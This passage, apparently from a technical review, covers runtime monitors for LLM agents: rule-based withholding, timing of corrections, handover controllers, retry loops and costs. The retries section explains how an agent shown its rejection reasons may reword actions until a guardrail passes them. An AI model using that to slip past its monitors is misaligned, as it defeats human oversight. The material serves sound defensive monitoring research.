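Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, compared a monitor built from simple rules with withholding the same number of answers at random. The monitor withheld an answer after a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random withholding would have reduced that share to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage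 points came from the rules' choice of which answers to withhold.

Those figures relied on a crude text comparison to decide which answers were wrong. Gurram then scored the runs with a program that recalculated what the tools should have returned. The monitor had declined to answer 186 of the tasks that the program could check. In a separate run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini got 100 of those 186 wrong. A random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers, so by this measure the monitor did worse than chance. Some of the gap may come from variation between the two runs, since identical runs disagreed on about 15% of the labels.

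The tool-error rule raised most of the useful alarms. The rule about numbers often flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Neither rule could detect a valid request for the wrong thing, such as the weather in Manchester instead of London, because the tool returns a normal result.

Beating random alarms is only a minimum requirement. In the robot tests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues reversed one monitor's scores so that it flagged the runs that looked healthiest. The reversed monitor still did better than random alarms in all four comparisons, but worse than having no monitor.

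### Correcting a run in progress

Feedback can save a run without starting again, if it arrives at the right moment. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, looked for that moment by trying every step. They took 1,864 recorded runs by two agents and replayed each one up to every step except the last. At each point they tried four kinds of correction and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 outcomes. The corrections were:

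- a prompt to reflect on the goal
- a critique with a suggested next action
- a next action written by a stronger model
- advice based on common failures in earlier runs

On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, correcting a successful run at a random step lowered its score with all four methods. The average loss reached 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this loss is chance, because a successful run can fail when the agent repeats its second half.

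The location of a mistake was a poor guide to where to correct it. In runs that a correction could save, the first step a model judged wrong usually came in the last third of the run, but corrections helped most in the middle. Correcting a step judged wrong even helped less than correcting one judged right. A step evaluator can therefore identify an error correctly and still prompt a correction at the wrong time.

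Li and colleagues trained a monitor to predict how much a correction would help. It uses 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty and intervenes only if the predicted benefit passes a threshold, which limits how many successful runs it disturbs. For one agent on AppWorld, it raised the success rate from 69.0% to 73.4%. The same monitor reached 71.6% when trained on labels of step correctness and 69.3% when trained to predict failure. The version trained to predict benefit improved results in all 12 settings tested, by 7.8 points on average. Most of the benefit came from the first correction in a run.

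In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) separated detecting a problem from giving advice. They argue that a language model asked to do both tends to find a problem even when none exists. Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect ten kinds of drift from normal working practice.

The system blocks the proposed action when it detects certain kinds of drift, such as editing code before locating the bug, submitting a fix without testing it, or repeating the same actions in a loop. For other kinds, it only gives advice. One example is spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase of the work, which may be necessary on a hard problem. The advice comes from a stored message or from a second language model, which the system consults at most once every five steps.

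The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent | Alone | Stored messages only | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The timing of advice mattered most for runs already going well. With DeepSeek-V3, advice every five steps caused the agent to fail 16 problems it had solved alone, compared with 2 under LivePlan. Some of the overall gain came from the adviser's greater ability, since the team chose a stronger model to advise each agent.

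### Handing over to a stronger model or a person

States with the same estimated risk can need different responses. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and compared continuing, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. Both kinds of state occurred throughout that range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the risk would not help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

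Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a controller to predict the value of each option. They tested it on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 could take over from a much smaller model.

| Rule for handing over | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted risk of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Highest predicted value | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The controller needs training data from both paths, and collecting it takes about twice the resources of letting the runs continue. The controller's advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer.

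Human review takes the most time. In the earlier example of rare failures, the monitor flagged 585 of 10,000 runs, and only 90 of those were real failures. A person would need about 49 hours to review all 585 at five minutes each. Reviewers who find mostly false alarms may also start approving everything.

### Retries

Letting an agent try again until the monitor approves turns monitoring back into search, with the same selection for the evaluator's errors.

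Suppose a guardrail mistakenly passes a bad action 10% of the time. If the agent makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 10% for one attempt, 27% for three and 65% for ten. Real attempts are not independent. An agent that proposes exactly the same action each time will usually get the same verdict, which lowers the risk. An agent that receives the reason for each rejection may learn how to word the action so that it passes, which raises it.

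Retries also limit the quality of accepted answers. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, and the evaluator passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The system returns the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |

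31% of the returned answers are wrong no matter how many attempts the operator allows, because each attempt gives wrong answers another chance to pass. On real tasks, the share of wrong answers rises with more attempts, since the problems still unsolved tend to be the hard ones.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect with programming exercises. Models kept writing solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set then showed which accepted solutions were wrong. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When wrong solutions were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

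A limit on retries has to account for the evaluator's error rate. To keep the chance of passing a bad action below 5%, the evaluator's error rate per attempt must be below about 1.7% with three independent attempts and 0.5% with ten. Designers should therefore test the evaluator together with its retry loop.

LivePlan blocks an agent at most five times in a row and then lets the action through, so that the agent doesn't get stuck. That may be acceptable for a skipped test, but a guardrail against harmful actions should instead end the run, as OSGuard's did after repeated blocks, or ask a person.

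### Running costs

Some monitors need very little time or computation. Gurram's rules took about 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model's own work, and Zhang and colleagues' controller took 1.4 milliseconds per decision. Wang and colleagues' small model added an estimated 0.1 to 0.6% to the agent's computation. A larger version with 4 billion parameters caught no more failures overall, and Vasudev and colleagues likewise found no gain from enlarging their critic from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Both teams trained on limited data, so larger evaluators may do better with more data.

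Evaluators that reason in words cost more and take longer. If a guardrail needs two seconds to check an action, a run with 50 actions takes 100 seconds longer. The software can avoid much of this delay by pausing only before actions that are hard to undo and checking the rest while the agent continues.

Another way to save money is to run a cheap check on every step and an expensive one only on the steps the first check flags. If the checks cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per step and the first flags a share $a$ of steps, the average cost per step is $c_1 + a\,c_2$. LivePlan does this with rules that took a few milliseconds and an adviser that cost 1 to 6 cents per task and added about 6 to 40 seconds. With MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Pro, it intervened 1.5 times per task on average, compared with 7.4 times when advice was given every five steps.

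A second check can also reduce the load on human reviewers. If a stronger evaluator read the 585 flagged runs and confirmed 90% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms, about 131 runs would reach a person. Reviewing them would take 11 hours instead of 49, and 62% of them would be real failures instead of 15%. However, the stronger evaluator would dismiss nine real failures, in addition to the ten that the first monitor never flagged.
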